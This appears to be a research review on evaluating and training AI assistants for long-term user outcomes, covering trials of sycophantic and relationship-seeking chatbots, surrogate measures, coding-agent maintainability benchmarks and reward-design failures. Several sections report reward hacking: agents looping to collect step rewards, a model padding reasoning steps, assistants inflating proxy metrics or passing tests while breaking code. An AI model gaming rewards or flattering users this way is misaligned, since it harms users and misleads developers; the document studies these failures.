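| How helpful the model was, month's average | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
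| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

First-session ratings exaggerated the appeal of the relationship-seeking versions almost threefold, compared with ratings a month later. Those versions were still slightly ahead at the twentieth session, but their ratings were falling by 0.17 points per session while those of the colder versions rose by 0.19. If both trends continued linearly, the lead would disappear after roughly 30 sessions, but the trial ended too early to test this.

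By the end of the month, the relationship-seeking versions had lost much of their appeal, but they left people sadder at the end of conversations and more interested in AI companionship. A company that measured long-term satisfaction by continued use, as recommender platforms did, would count this as success. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one additional person came to want the AI more while liking it less.

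The trial's clearest reversal came from the conversation topic, which the researchers also randomized. People who discussed emotional matters initially liked the model 3.9 points more than those who discussed politics, but after four weeks their emotional health was slightly worse than the politics group's, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with a second trial, in which 1,506 people used the AI only once, suggests that the emotional conversations did no direct harm and that the political ones did some good. People weren't randomly assigned to the two trials, so this explanation is less certain than the difference between the topics.

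### Null results and lasting benefits

Advice sometimes looks worse when measured immediately than it later turns out to be. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,302 British adults to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. The researchers contacted the participants again two to three weeks later, and about 95% responded.

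Three quarters of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 60% of the hobby group. Immediately after the conversation, the problem group's well-being was slightly lower than the hobby group's, by 0.09 on a combined score. At the follow-up, the difference was 0.02 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. An evaluator judging by well-being would therefore have favored the hobby chat at the end of the session but had no reason to prefer either conversation at the follow-up.

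This null result covers one session with an ordinary sample of adults, and an added filter blocked the few replies it flagged as harmful. Everyone talked to an AI, so the trial can't show whether talking to one is better than not doing so. It does show that people act on an assistant's advice, including in more than 60% of high-stakes cases. But *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people rarely adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications.

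Assistants built for a specific purpose have produced some lasting benefits. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), people had one session with a chatbot designed to change how they thought about a breakup. Among the 173 who answered a questionnaire a month later, distress had fallen by 9.8 points in the treatment group and 7.3 in the control group. This effect was small (0.26 standard deviations), weaker than after a week, and came from an exploratory analysis. The well-being app in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), which people used for about 5 to 20 minutes a week, produced very small gains in positive mood and well-being, and no significant change in depression, anxiety or stress.

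In the trials, an immediate advantage more often faded or brought no lasting benefit than reversed, and the evidence of reversal comes mainly from sycophantic or emotional conversations. The trials therefore don't support a general rule that advice people like will harm them later. None of them trained a model on immediate ratings and then followed its users, and *RLHS* did so only for simulated purchases, so the effect of such training on people's later lives remains untested.

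### The case for training on well-being

*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that providers offer at least one widely accessible mode trained and evaluated for users' long-term well-being. Users would have to switch it on, and ordinary preference training would remain the default for tasks like coding and summarizing. Users could ask the assistant to act as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks along with them, or a coach that challenges them.

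Anderson and colleagues' main example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable answer each time. Over several weeks, such answers can keep the user from facing the situation honestly, but an evaluator who sees one reply at a time has no reason to mark any of them down. They therefore want some of the training signal to come from comparing how whole series of conversations end, for example in regret or in greater clarity. An easier method would be to score single replies for qualities that psychologists associate with well-being, such as offering emotional support without endorsing the user's interpretation. Researchers would first have to check that these qualities predict how people fare.

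One objection is that well-being is too hard to measure. Follow-up surveys are noisy, many people ignore them, and collecting the data could turn into surveillance. Anderson and colleagues reply that companies already optimize for substitutes like engagement, which nobody audits even though they also affect people's lives. They suggest brief, voluntary follow-ups that protect privacy and are used at first only for evaluation.

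The small effects in the trials suggest why it makes sense to begin there. Suppose one assistant raises later well-being by 0.05 standard deviations more than another, about the largest effect on emotional health that Kirk and colleagues' results allow. By a standard calculation, a company would need about 6,300 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is feasible for a product with hundreds of millions of users. But if the company compared one user of each assistant, the user of the better one would report higher well-being only about 51% of the time. Averaged over thousands of users, such a weak label can help to choose between two finished models, but it gives very little guidance on which reply to reinforce.

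Another objection is that the mode would be paternalistic, because the developer has to decide what is good for people and then train an assistant to steer them toward it. Anderson and colleagues answer that users would choose the mode, see a short reason whenever the assistant pushed back, and be able to overrule it or switch the mode off. They want the reasons to refer to goals the user has stated. They also concede that defaults, labels and interface design would still influence people, and say that someone should audit these too.

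Sharma and colleagues' framework strengthens the objection. They argue that an AI risks disempowering users when it substitutes its own value judgments for theirs, even when this is meant to help. By that standard, a coach that tells a user to leave a partner could do the same kind of harm as a flatterer that calls the partner toxic. A coach that asks what the user wants from the relationship would be safer, but its effect on well-being might be even harder to measure.

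Making the mode voluntary also creates a problem, because users' immediate preferences would affect whether they choose it. Most of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants preferred the sycophantic style, so the people with the most to gain from a coach may never switch one on. Some might do so in a calm moment, before they want reassurance, much as Strotz trusted plans that people make well in advance. But they could still switch back when they want reassurance.

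A provider could change the product without changing the training, for instance by adding instructions or warnings. Anderson and colleagues expect this to fail because the interface would have to counteract the model's learned tendency to please. The GPT-4o episode provides mixed evidence. OpenAI reported that new instructions removed much of the problem within hours, but it still replaced the model the next day.

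A user's consent doesn't settle what the assistant owes other people. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the person waiting for an apology took no part in the conversation and could not rate the response. Anderson and colleagues propose adding constraints on harm to others, which would apply even when the user is satisfied both now and later.

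## Waiting for late outcomes or predicting them from early signs

A developer who wants verdicts to cover consequences months away can wait for those consequences or predict them from something measurable today. Waiting bases verdicts on what actually happened, but yields fewer and noisier ones. Suppose good advice improves a user's situation by 1 point. Ratings at the end of the conversation vary by about 1 point for unrelated reasons, but the user's situation three months later varies by 5, because so much else has happened. Detecting the same difference then takes 5² = 25 times as many labels. If only 40% of users answer the later question, it takes more than 60 times as many conversations. By then, the company may also have replaced the model that gave the advice.

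Predictions are available immediately for every conversation, whether they come from a simulator, as in the shopping experiments, or from early measurements. But an agent trained on predictions is rewarded for anything that raises them, even if it doesn't improve the outcome.

### When to judge and when to pay

Employers face a similar decision when the results of a worker's effort appear only gradually. *Only Time Will Tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) analyzes when the employer should pay. Waiting provides more evidence about what the worker did, but the worker is less patient than the employer and so wants more money if payment comes later.

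In the 2019 draft of the paper, the worker chooses once between careful work and careless work, which takes less effort. The employer can't observe the choice, sees signals that arrive over time, and commits in advance to a payment rule. Payments can't be negative. If neither side minds risk, the cheapest bonus rewards only the track record that points most strongly to careful work. The informativeness of that record at time t is

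I(t) = 1 − (its probability after careless work) / (its probability after careful work)

I(t) never falls, because it covers the whole record and the employer can always ignore new signals. The latest signal alone may be less informative. For example, a stock price five years after a decision may reveal little about it, so an evaluator who waits should also keep the early evidence.

The worker has reason to work carefully only if the bonus is worth at least Δk / I(t) to them, where Δk is the cost of the extra effort. Delaying the bonus until time t multiplies its cost to the employer by e^(Δr·t), where Δr is the difference between the two sides' discount rates. The employer therefore does best to wait until the growth rate of I(t) has fallen to Δr, unless the worker needs a larger payment to take the job at all.

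Suppose a client hires a contractor to write a program. After careful work the program breaks down at a rate of 10% a month, and after careless work at 30%. The best evidence of careful work is that the program hasn't broken down yet, so I(t) = 1 − e^(−0.2t). Let careful work cost the contractor $1,000 in extra effort, and let Δr be 5% a month.

| Month of the bonus | Informativeness | Client's expected cost |
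|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | $5,800 |
| 8 | 0.80 | $1,870 |
| 24 | 0.99 | $3,350 |

After one month, a careless contractor would probably still collect the bonus, so the bonus has to be very large to encourage care. After 24 months, the evidence is nearly conclusive, but the contractor wants a lot of compensation for the wait. The best time is after about 8 months, or about 15 if Δr is only 1%.

Early results can even be misleading. In one of the draft's examples, a short-term strategy succeeds half the time in every period, while the long-term strategy the employer wants succeeds a third of the time in the first period and five ninths of the time in the second. An early success is therefore evidence that the worker chose the short-term strategy. Over two periods, a failure followed by a success is the strongest evidence of the long-term strategy, and a worker who succeeds twice gets no bonus.

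The argument about information also applies to trained models, but delay causes different problems. The developer doesn't have to increase a reward because it comes late. If a complaint arrives after three months, the developer can still apply it at full weight to the reply that caused it, because γ discounts steps within an episode, not the time it takes to collect a label. But while waiting, the developer has fewer labels to train on and may release several new versions. A late label about an old version can still help train its successor if the successor gives similar replies.

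The rule of paying only for the best record doesn't carry over to training an assistant. It depends on payments that can't fall below zero, whereas a developer can use negative rewards and learn from every record. It also assumes the worker makes a single choice after hearing the payment rule. An assistant makes many choices whose effects mix, and training can reinforce behavior that earned reward even if the model was never given the rule.

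### Early measures that stand in for late ones

A *surrogate outcome* is an early measure that stands in for a late one, as tumor size stands in for survival in some cancer trials. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several such measures. Their method needs an experiment that records the early measures but not yet the late outcome, and an older set of data that contains both. From the older data, the researchers learn to predict the late outcome. The prediction is the *surrogate index*, and the treatment's effect on the index equals its effect on the late outcome if three conditions hold:

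- *Unconfoundedness.* The experiment assigns the treatment at random, or as good as randomly once researchers adjust for people's known characteristics.
- *Surrogacy.* Among people with the same early measures and characteristics, knowing who got the treatment doesn't help to predict the late outcome.
- *Comparability.* The same early measures and characteristics predict the same late outcome in both sets of data.

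Suppose a shop tests a new version of its assistant and wants to know how satisfied buyers will be with their laptops after six months, on a scale from 0 to 100. In older data, each extra hour of use in the first week predicts 3 more points of satisfaction, and each early support request predicts 8 fewer. The new version raises first-week use by 2 hours and support requests by 0.25 per buyer. The predicted effect on satisfaction is 3 × 2 − 8 × 0.25 = +4 points.

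Suppose the new version also talks buyers into a warranty that they later regret, which subtracts 5 points. The true effect is then −1, and surrogacy fails because neither early measure reflects the warranty. Comparability could fail if the older data came from students, while the new buyers edit video for a living and use the laptop for longer because it is slow. If each additional hour predicts 1 point less for them, the effect is −2 − 2 = −4.

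Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training program for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, where earlier researchers had followed participants for nine years. They set aside the late results from Riverside and used data from three other places to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments were related to late outcomes.

| Estimate | Effect on the employment rate |
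|---|---|
| Measured over nine years | 6.4 points |
| Average over the first six quarters | 11.7 points |
| Surrogate index from one quarter | 1.1 points |
| Surrogate index from six quarters | 6.1 points |

The program's benefit faded, so the early average was nearly twice the true effect. The six-quarter index came very close to the true effect, seven and a half years before it could be measured directly.

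The match doesn't prove that the conditions held. With six quarters of data, Athey and colleagues found no sign that surrogacy failed, but their test rejected comparability. Without assuming surrogacy, the data are consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points, so the precise estimate depends heavily on that assumption. These tests require late outcomes, which a developer with a new assistant doesn't have yet. Athey and colleagues therefore propose building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies.

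### How optimization breaks a surrogate

An index learned from past versions of the shop's assistant reflects how first-week use related to satisfaction when nobody was trying to increase use. Suppose the shop now trains the assistant on the index, and it learns to send daily reminders that add 2 hours of use. The index rises by 6 points, but satisfaction stays the same. The more behaviors the training process tries, the more likely it is to find one that raises the index without raising satisfaction.

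Athey and colleagues describe the same problem in advertising. Clicks predict purchases when advertisements are informative, but clickbait attracts clicks from people who have no interest in the product. Athey and colleagues suggest adding a measure such as time spent on the website, which should reduce the error. This helps in judging a given advertisement, but an agent that keeps optimizing may find ways to raise both measures without increasing purchases.

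To detect the problem, the shop can keep collecting late outcomes for a random sample of the current assistant's customers. If the reminders haven't made buyers happier after six months, refitting the index will lower the weight on hours of use. Until then, the assistant keeps training on the old index, so the developer has reason to limit how far its behavior can change between checks.

### Professors who raise grades now or later

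*Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) compared two early measures of calculus professors' teaching, their students' grades in the course and their students' evaluations, with a late one, the same students' grades in later courses that build on calculus. The data cover 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random and requires everyone to take the later courses. The calculus professors followed one syllabus, gave the same exams and divided the grading by question, so none could raise their own students' scores by grading leniently.

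| Measures used to rank the professors | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|
| Calculus grades and student evaluations | 0.36 |
| Calculus grades and later grades | −0.68 |
| Student evaluations and later grades | −0.31 |

The professor who ranked last on later grades came sixth in student evaluations and seventh on calculus grades.

The −0.68 correlation probably exaggerates the conflict. Carrell and West calculated it from smoothed estimates for individual professors, and smoothing can make a relation look stronger than it is. The variances and covariance in their model imply a correlation of only about −0.15, and the covariance isn't significantly different from zero. Other results are stronger evidence of the conflict. Students of professors with better evaluations got lower later grades. This held for all six evaluation questions the study reports, and the relation was significant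 at the 5% level for three of them. Associate and full professors' effect on calculus grades was 0.69 standard deviations below that of lecturers, but their effect on later grades was 0.70 standard deviations above.

Carrell and West can only speculate about the reason. All the professors saw the exam in advance, so the less experienced ones may have stuck closely to what it covered while the others taught the subject more broadly.

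Students with higher calculus grades presumably get higher engineering grades too, since able students do well in both. But calculus grades are still a poor surrogate for judging professors, because a professor can raise them in ways that don't help students later. A developer who finds that satisfied users fare better on average could make the same mistake by assuming that an assistant that makes users more satisfied will also make them fare better.

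### Code that passes today's tests

An agent can write code that passes every test today but makes the program harder to change next year. Researchers can study this without waiting by having an agent work through months of changes from a project's history.

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from real projects, each covering an average of 233 days of development. The agent works toward the final version in up to 20 rounds, and its earlier changes stay in the code. Most of the 20 models tested broke previously working code in more than three quarters of the tasks. Only two models, both versions of Claude Opus, avoided this in more than half of the tasks.

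The benchmark's overall score weights round i by γⁱ, where γ is at least 1. When γ is above 1, later rounds count more, the reverse of ordinary discounting. Suppose one agent scores 0.6 and then 0.4, and another scores 0.3 and then 0.6. The first agent leads by 0.50 to 0.45 at γ = 1 but trails by 0.47 to 0.50 at γ = 2. In the benchmark's results, models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and MiniMax dropped in the rankings as γ increased, while the Kimi, GLM and Qwen models rose. Chen and colleagues suspect that the companies' training strategies explain the difference, but they didn't test this.

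In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents write programs from scratch and then extend them as the requirements changed. The best of 15 models, GPT 5.5, passed all tests at 14.8% of the 196 stages, and no model completed any of the 36 problems without a failure. In 77% of runs, complexity became more concentrated in a few oversized functions. Telling the agents to write cleaner code improved their initial code but didn't slow its decline in quality. Newer models may do better, since Chen and colleagues found that each company's newer models always outscored its older ones.

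Later stages may be harder, so falling scores don't prove that the agents' own code caused the decline. To test this, researchers can give an agent the same task twice, starting once from human code and once from agent code. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, removed functions from real programs and had agents rewrite them, keeping only versions that passed the same tests as the human originals. On the next task, agents scored lower when starting from agent code than from human code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 percentage points, and higher in three.

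In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also kept the code that failed its tests. They had agents make sequences of three changes in 50 Python projects, and ran each later task starting from the developers' code and from the agent's own. The table shows how often the agent completed the new task with all earlier tests passing.

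| State of the agent's own code at the start | Pairs of runs | From developers' code | From the agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

Some of the gap for failing code is automatic, because an old failure counts against the agent until the agent fixes it. But agents also completed the new task itself 7.6 points less often when they started from failing code. They had no measurable disadvantage when the code passed all earlier tests.

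Once the earlier tests pass, knowing whether an agent or a developer wrote the code hardly helps predict success on the next task, which is close to the surrogacy condition. Passing all earlier tests, not only those for the latest change, therefore looks like a useful early sign of maintainable code. But Pan and colleagues kept the tests hidden from the agents. Agents trained on these tests might learn to pass them while breaking behavior that the tests don't cover.

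Patel and colleagues did find a disadvantage in code that passed its tests. The clearest predictors were small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors, which the tests had presumably missed. More thorough tests might therefore explain why Pan and colleagues found no such disadvantage, although the two studies also used different models and tasks.

Measures of coding style are less promising. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, 15 of 20 models beat human programmers on a tool that checks conventions such as naming and line length, but all 20 did worse on an index that takes complexity into account. Complexity may also be a weak guide, since Patel and colleagues found that standard measures of it generally didn't explain which code caused later failures. Agents made the later changes in all four benchmarks, so the results don't show how hard the code would be for human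 programmers to maintain.

### Asking users again

A developer who wants users' later judgments of advice usually has to ask for them, because nobody can rerun a user's life with different advice. Gebreegziabher and colleagues do this with a browser extension. A language model sorts each conversation with an assistant into topics such as travel or shopping. When the user opens an email on the same topic, the extension compares the email's words with the conversation's. If more than half of the distinct words across the two texts appear in both, it prompts the user to rate the conversation again.

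These second ratings came an average of 44 hours after the first. Users changed 40 trust ratings, lowering 32 of them. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it no longer applied. Two days is long enough to discover a mistake like this, but too short to judge advice about a career or a large purchase.

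The method intrudes considerably on users' privacy. The extension reads conversations and emails, and records the websites the user visits, the page titles, and the times of the visits. The browsing record stays on the user's computer, and at each follow-up the user decides whether to share the part between the conversation and the email. Most participants were comfortable with this, but three of the eight wanted finer control, such as approving individual web addresses. Asking each time protects users better than blanket permission does, but the shared data will probably leave out the decisions that people most want to keep private.

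A later rating isn't necessarily more accurate. A matching email doesn't show that the user followed the advice, and outcome bias can distort the new rating. Being surveyed can also change how people answer. One participant became more critical of the assistant's flattering tone because the surveys kept drawing attention to it.

Even so, a service with a million conversations a day could ask users for late ratings of 1% of them and, if 40% replied, collect 4,000 ratings a day. That would be enough to check whether immediate ratings still predict later ones after each change to the model. But the check would cover only people who are willing to answer and, with an extension like this one, to let software read their email. If immediate ratings predict later ones differently for everyone else, comparability fails and the check could miss a problem.

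## Far-sighted agents trained on step-by-step approval

Evaluators can predict an outcome long before it arrives by rating how promising each of the agent's actions looks. A myopic agent can learn a lot from these ratings. But an agent that maximizes their sum counts the same predicted outcome again at every step, so it can get a higher total by staying close to success than by completing the task.

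Suppose the shopper loses 1 point of patience with each message from the assistant and gains 6 points by buying a suitable laptop. The assistant has just learned what the shopper needs. If it recommends a suitable laptop now, the shopper ends up 5 points better off. If it asks a pointless question first, the shopper can end up 4 points better off, because the assistant can still recommend the laptop next. An evaluator who rates each message by the best outcome still possible after it gives the recommendation 5 and the question 4.

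A myopic agent correctly makes the recommendation, which earns 5 and ends the conversation. An agent that adds up ratings can instead keep asking pointless questions, for a return of 4/(1 − γ). This return is higher than 5 at any γ above 0.2, and it is 40 at γ = 0.9. A real evaluator would probably lose patience and start rating the questions lower, so the danger depends on how people give feedback in practice.

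### The positive circuits argument

Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), named this the *positive circuits* problem. They studied tasks in which an agent has to reach a goal while a person rewards or punishes it by pressing one of two keys. Their argument has three premises:

1. *People give mostly positive reward.* In an earlier study by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 trainers gave more rewards than punishments in the first quarter of the session, when agents generally perform worst. Knox and Stone also examined data from 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car. Of these, 45 gave more positive reward than negative, and one gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents couldn't clear even 10 lines a game, and their trainers still gave mostly positive reward.
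2. *Some loop earns net positive reward.* In many tasks, the agent can return to where it started, for example by walking in a circle. If most reward is positive, at least one such loop probably earns more than it loses.
3. *Reaching the goal ends the income.* The episode stops there, and the agent gets nothing more.

With γ = 1, the loop's total grows without limit, so no finite reward for reaching the goal can match it. Discounting limits the total but can leave it very high. At γ = 0.99, a loop that averages 0.5 per step is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50 (the formula in the 2012 paper misprints this as 100). An agent one step from the goal would then need a reward of more than 50 to take that step.

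The second premise is the easiest to doubt, because a trainer could punish the agent whenever it turns back. Knox and Stone thought people might find it very unnatural to keep every possible loop unprofitable, and they ran two experiments to test this.

### Nineteen trainers and a car that stopped arriving

In the *mountain car* task, a car has to drive back and forth between two hills until it can reach the top of one. Knox and Stone fitted a separate reward model to the feedback of each of 19 people who had trained an agent on this task. They then trained new agents on each model at 15 values of γ, over 4,000 attempts of at most 400 steps.

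At γ = 1, the agents finished with the worst possible performance on all 19 models, and at γ = 0.99 they did so on 18. Yet for every model, the agent collected more predicted human reward per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. The agents with γ = 1 performed well at first but got worse during training. Knox and Stone watched five of them, and each was driving around roughly the same loop.

However, these people had trained a myopic agent, and Knox and Stone strongly suspect that trainers adjust to the agent they are training. Trainers have reason to reward a myopic agent for every good step, and the same people might have treated a far-sighted agent differently.

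In the second experiment, people therefore trained agents that were already using the γ under test. Forty-two people recruited online taught a simulated robot to find water in a 30-cell maze, where the shortest route took 19 steps. Success fell steadily as γ rose from 0 through 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 to 1. Compared with γ = 0, the drop was significant at 0.9 (p = 0.03) and 1 (p = 0.0006), but not at 0.7. Each group had only 7 to 10 people, so the experiment could detect only large differences.

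The trainers adapted, but few adapted enough. At γ = 0, all of them gave mostly positive reward, while at 0.99 and above most gave mostly negative reward. One person training an agent with γ = 0.9 reported that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked." Still, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one profitable loop, including half of those from trainers who had given mostly negative reward. At every γ, the agents that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of positive to negative reward than those that did.

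### Letting the task continue

A designer could remove profitable loops by making every reward negative, so that the agent hurries to the end. This works only if every ending is good. If a driving agent loses a point every second and crashing would stop the losses sooner than arriving, it has reason to crash.

Knox and Stone tried a different solution in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013). When the robot reached the water, they sent it back to the start and let it count the rewards it earned afterwards, so reaching the goal led to more reward.

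This helps because generous rewards no longer favor slow policies. Suppose a trainer adds c to every reward. In a task that never ends, this adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy, so the best policy stays the same. In a task that ends after T steps, it adds c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), which is larger when the agent takes longer. In the shop, an assistant that moves on to a new shopper after each sale could earn 4 for a useful question and 5 for a recommendation, an average of 4.5 per message, while one that keeps asking pointless questions earns only 4.

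With 107 new trainers, success in the maze was similar at every γ below 1, and highest at 0.99. To test what the successful agents had learned, Knox and Stone started each one from ten different cells off the best route, and 18 of the 19 agents with γ = 0.99 found the water from all ten. When they blocked the usual route, 9 of these 19 found another way, compared with only one agent with γ = 0.9, one with γ = 1, and none with γ below 0.9. The far-sighted agents had apparently learned where the goal was, whereas the myopic ones had learned which steps to take. The main attraction of far-sighted training is that an agent that knows the goal may find a better route than its trainer knows.

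The maze was small enough for the agent to update its estimates for all 30 cells about 40 times per step. In larger problems, most algorithms focus their updates on situations close to those the agent has visited. Knox and Stone tried such an algorithm on the continuing maze, and the agent took an average of 272 steps to first reach the water, compared with 93 for the algorithm that updated every cell. They suspect that positive reward was again the cause. Estimates start at zero and rise when the agent receives reward, so the agent rates familiar cells above unexplored ones. In mountain car, making the task continuing improved performance by up to 153 steps per attempt, but performance still fell as γ rose above 0.7.

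Knox and Stone also added a pit that was closer to the start than the water was. When reaching either the pit or the water ended the attempt, the thorough algorithm did worse than the one that concentrated on nearby cells (p = 0.04), possibly because the thorough one was better at finding profitable loops. Improving the learning algorithm without changing the feedback can therefore make the agent's behavior worse. Knox and Stone recommended myopic agents for applications at the time and far-sighted ones for research.

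### Reward, value and advantage

The ratings in the shop example were accurate, but the agent added up numbers that already included the future. An evaluator's verdict on one step can mean at least three things:

- *Reward* is what the step itself contributes, such as the 1 point of patience that a message costs.
- *Value* is the total from this step onward if the agent acts well afterwards.
- *Advantage* is the value of this step minus the value of acting as well as possible. In another version, the comparison is with what the agent usually does.

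Suppose the assistant doesn't yet know what the shopper needs. It can ask a useful question, or guess immediately and sell a laptop worth only 2 on average, because the laptop may not suit them. The table gives all three readings for γ = 1.

| Message | Reward | Value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a useful question | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| Guess without asking | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| After the useful question, recommend a suitable laptop | 5 | 5 | 0 |
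| After the useful question, ask a pointless one | −1 | 4 | −1 |

An agent that adds up rewards asks the useful question and then makes the recommendation, for a total of 4. A myopic agent trained on the same rewards guesses, because guessing scores 1 and asking scores −1. If the verdicts are values, the myopic agent acts correctly, but the agent that adds them up asks pointless questions forever. Advantages work for both agents because the best action always scores 0 and every other action scores less, so no loop of actions can increase the total.

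People's feedback often isn't reward in this sense. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, cite behavioral evidence that human trainers don't typically give one-step reward. They also say that an earlier algorithm was based on the observation that people praise an action when it improves on the agent's recent behavior. Such praise reflects the action's advantage over what the agent usually does. By definition, these advantages average zero over the agent's own actions, so adding up later ones contributes noise but doesn't favor delay. However, the feedback has to be updated as the agent improves. If a reward model keeps giving an expert agent the praise that a trainer gave it as a beginner, the average is no longer zero.

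Shah and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges when trainers give reward, this kind of advantage, or 1 for the intended action and 0 for any other. Their proof for the 1-or-0 case assumes that the 1s can continue forever. In a maze that ends at the goal, an agent one step from it could step back for 0 and forward for 1 indefinitely, averaging 0.5 per step.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

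The same question arises when evaluators compare clips. Suppose an agent in a maze gets a reward of −1 for every step, and an evaluator sees two clips of two steps each. The agent walks toward the goal in one and away from it in the other. The rewards in each clip add up to −2, so the formula that Christiano and colleagues used predicts that the evaluator is equally likely to choose either, although most people would presumably choose the clip where the agent gets closer to the goal.

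*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains such choices by *regret*, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible behavior. Walking toward the goal has a regret of 0. Walking away has a regret of 4, because the agent has used two steps and needs two more to get back. A clip's regret is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed, so if people choose by regret, a developer who fits a reward model to their choices learns advantages instead of rewards.

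If the model learned the advantages perfectly, treating them as rewards would be a harmless mistake. An agent that adds up exact advantages has the same optimal policies at every discount factor γ, and it learns faster than with the true rewards because each advantage already reflects future rewards.

Errors in the learned scores can make the mistake harmful. If both clips in every comparison are the same length, adding a constant to every score doesn't change any predicted choice, so the data don't determine where zero lies. Adding 2 to every advantage in the table gives a pointless question a score of +1, and a patient agent asks such questions forever. Subtracting 4 instead gives the guess a score of −7 and the useful question followed by the recommendation a total of −8, so the agent guesses to end the conversation sooner.

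Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small mazes with artificial preferences that followed the regret model. Over 1,080 runs, they compared an agent that added up the scores with one that simply took the highest-scoring action at each step. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers correctly predicted which agent would do better from whether the highest-scoring loop had a positive or negative total. A positive total keeps the agent that adds up scores from finishing, and a negative total makes it seek an ending. Both agents were nearly optimal in the other two runs.

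Designers can reduce the bias by including clips that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of zero. This moved the best scores closer to zero, but not all the way. Knox and colleagues conclude that mistaking advantage for reward isn't ruinous on average, but that it often gives the agent an arbitrary tendency to seek or avoid the end of a task. They consider it simpler and better for the agent to take the highest-scoring action. This advice depends on people choosing by regret, and they cite their own earlier experiments with human preferences as evidence that people do.

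The regret model also offers a justification for how developers train chat assistants. Knox and colleagues describe single-reply training like InstructGPT's as setting γ = 0 across turns. If the scores are rewards, this leaves out the rest of the conversation for no stated reason, but if they are advantages, picking the highest-scoring reply is the right policy for the whole conversation. The scores are advantages only if evaluators foresee how each reply affects what follows. An evaluator who prefers the promise of an all-day battery because it sounds confident hasn't considered those effects.

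### Adding up the steps of an argument

Language models can run into a version of positive circuits within a single answer. Developers sometimes train a *process reward model*, which scores every step of a solution instead of only the final result. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a model trained to maximize the sum of these scores. Thinking steps scored well, so the model learned to produce only those and never solved the problem.

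The paper's remedy is to replace the sum with the minimum, so that the value of a step is the lowest score among that step and all later ones. Ten thinking steps that score 0.9 each sum to 9, while a complete solution in three steps that score 0.95 each sums to only 2.85. With the minimum, the values are 0.9 and 0.95, so the complete solution gets the higher value. An additional step can lower the minimum but can't raise it, which removes the incentive to pad.

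Scoring a solution by the minimum over its steps changes the agent's objective. A solution with one weak step is now worth no more than one in which every step is equally weak. This makes sense for a proof, where one wrong step can invalidate everything. It suits a conversation less well, because an assistant can make an awkward remark in one turn and still help in the next.

Another solution is to reward the agent for changes in the predicted final result. *From Reasoning to Agentic* describes an older method of this kind, in which each step's credit is the prediction after the step minus the prediction before it. If the predicted chance of success goes from 0.5 to 0.7, then 0.6, and the task finally succeeds, the credits are +0.2, −0.1 and +0.4. They add up to the final result minus the initial prediction, however many steps the agent takes. A loop that returns to the same prediction adds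 no net credit. An agent that makes its work look more promising than it is gains credit at first but loses it at the end if the final verdict is accurate.

### Judging whole conversations

Developers can avoid step scores by asking evaluators to compare complete conversations. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, argue that evaluators often can't judge a single turn. When a user gives too little information, a clarifying question may be better than a direct answer, but an evaluator can't tell without seeing the user's reply and how the assistant uses it.

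Their main experiment simulates a teacher and a student. The student has a preferred way of learning, such as discussion or hands-on activities, which the teacher has to discover. A Google model, Gemini Ultra, compared pairs of lessons using a description of good teaching. The researchers trained the teacher in several ways:

- *Single-turn RLHF* used comparisons of two replies at the same point in a lesson. The judge had to consider their effect on the rest of the conversation.
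- *Single-turn RLHF with simulation* continued the lesson to the end after each reply, then had the judge compare the complete lessons.
- *Multi-turn RLHF* fitted a reward model to comparisons of complete lessons and trained the teacher on the score at the end.
- *Multi-turn preference optimization* used no reward model. It trained the teacher to produce lessons that would win comparisons against its own current lessons.

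When the teacher model had 3 billion parameters, Gemini Ultra rated multi-turn RLHF above single-turn RLHF in 82% of comparisons, and the best version of multi-turn preference optimization above single-turn RLHF in 95%. When the teacher model was about a quarter of that size, the figures were 55% and 72%.

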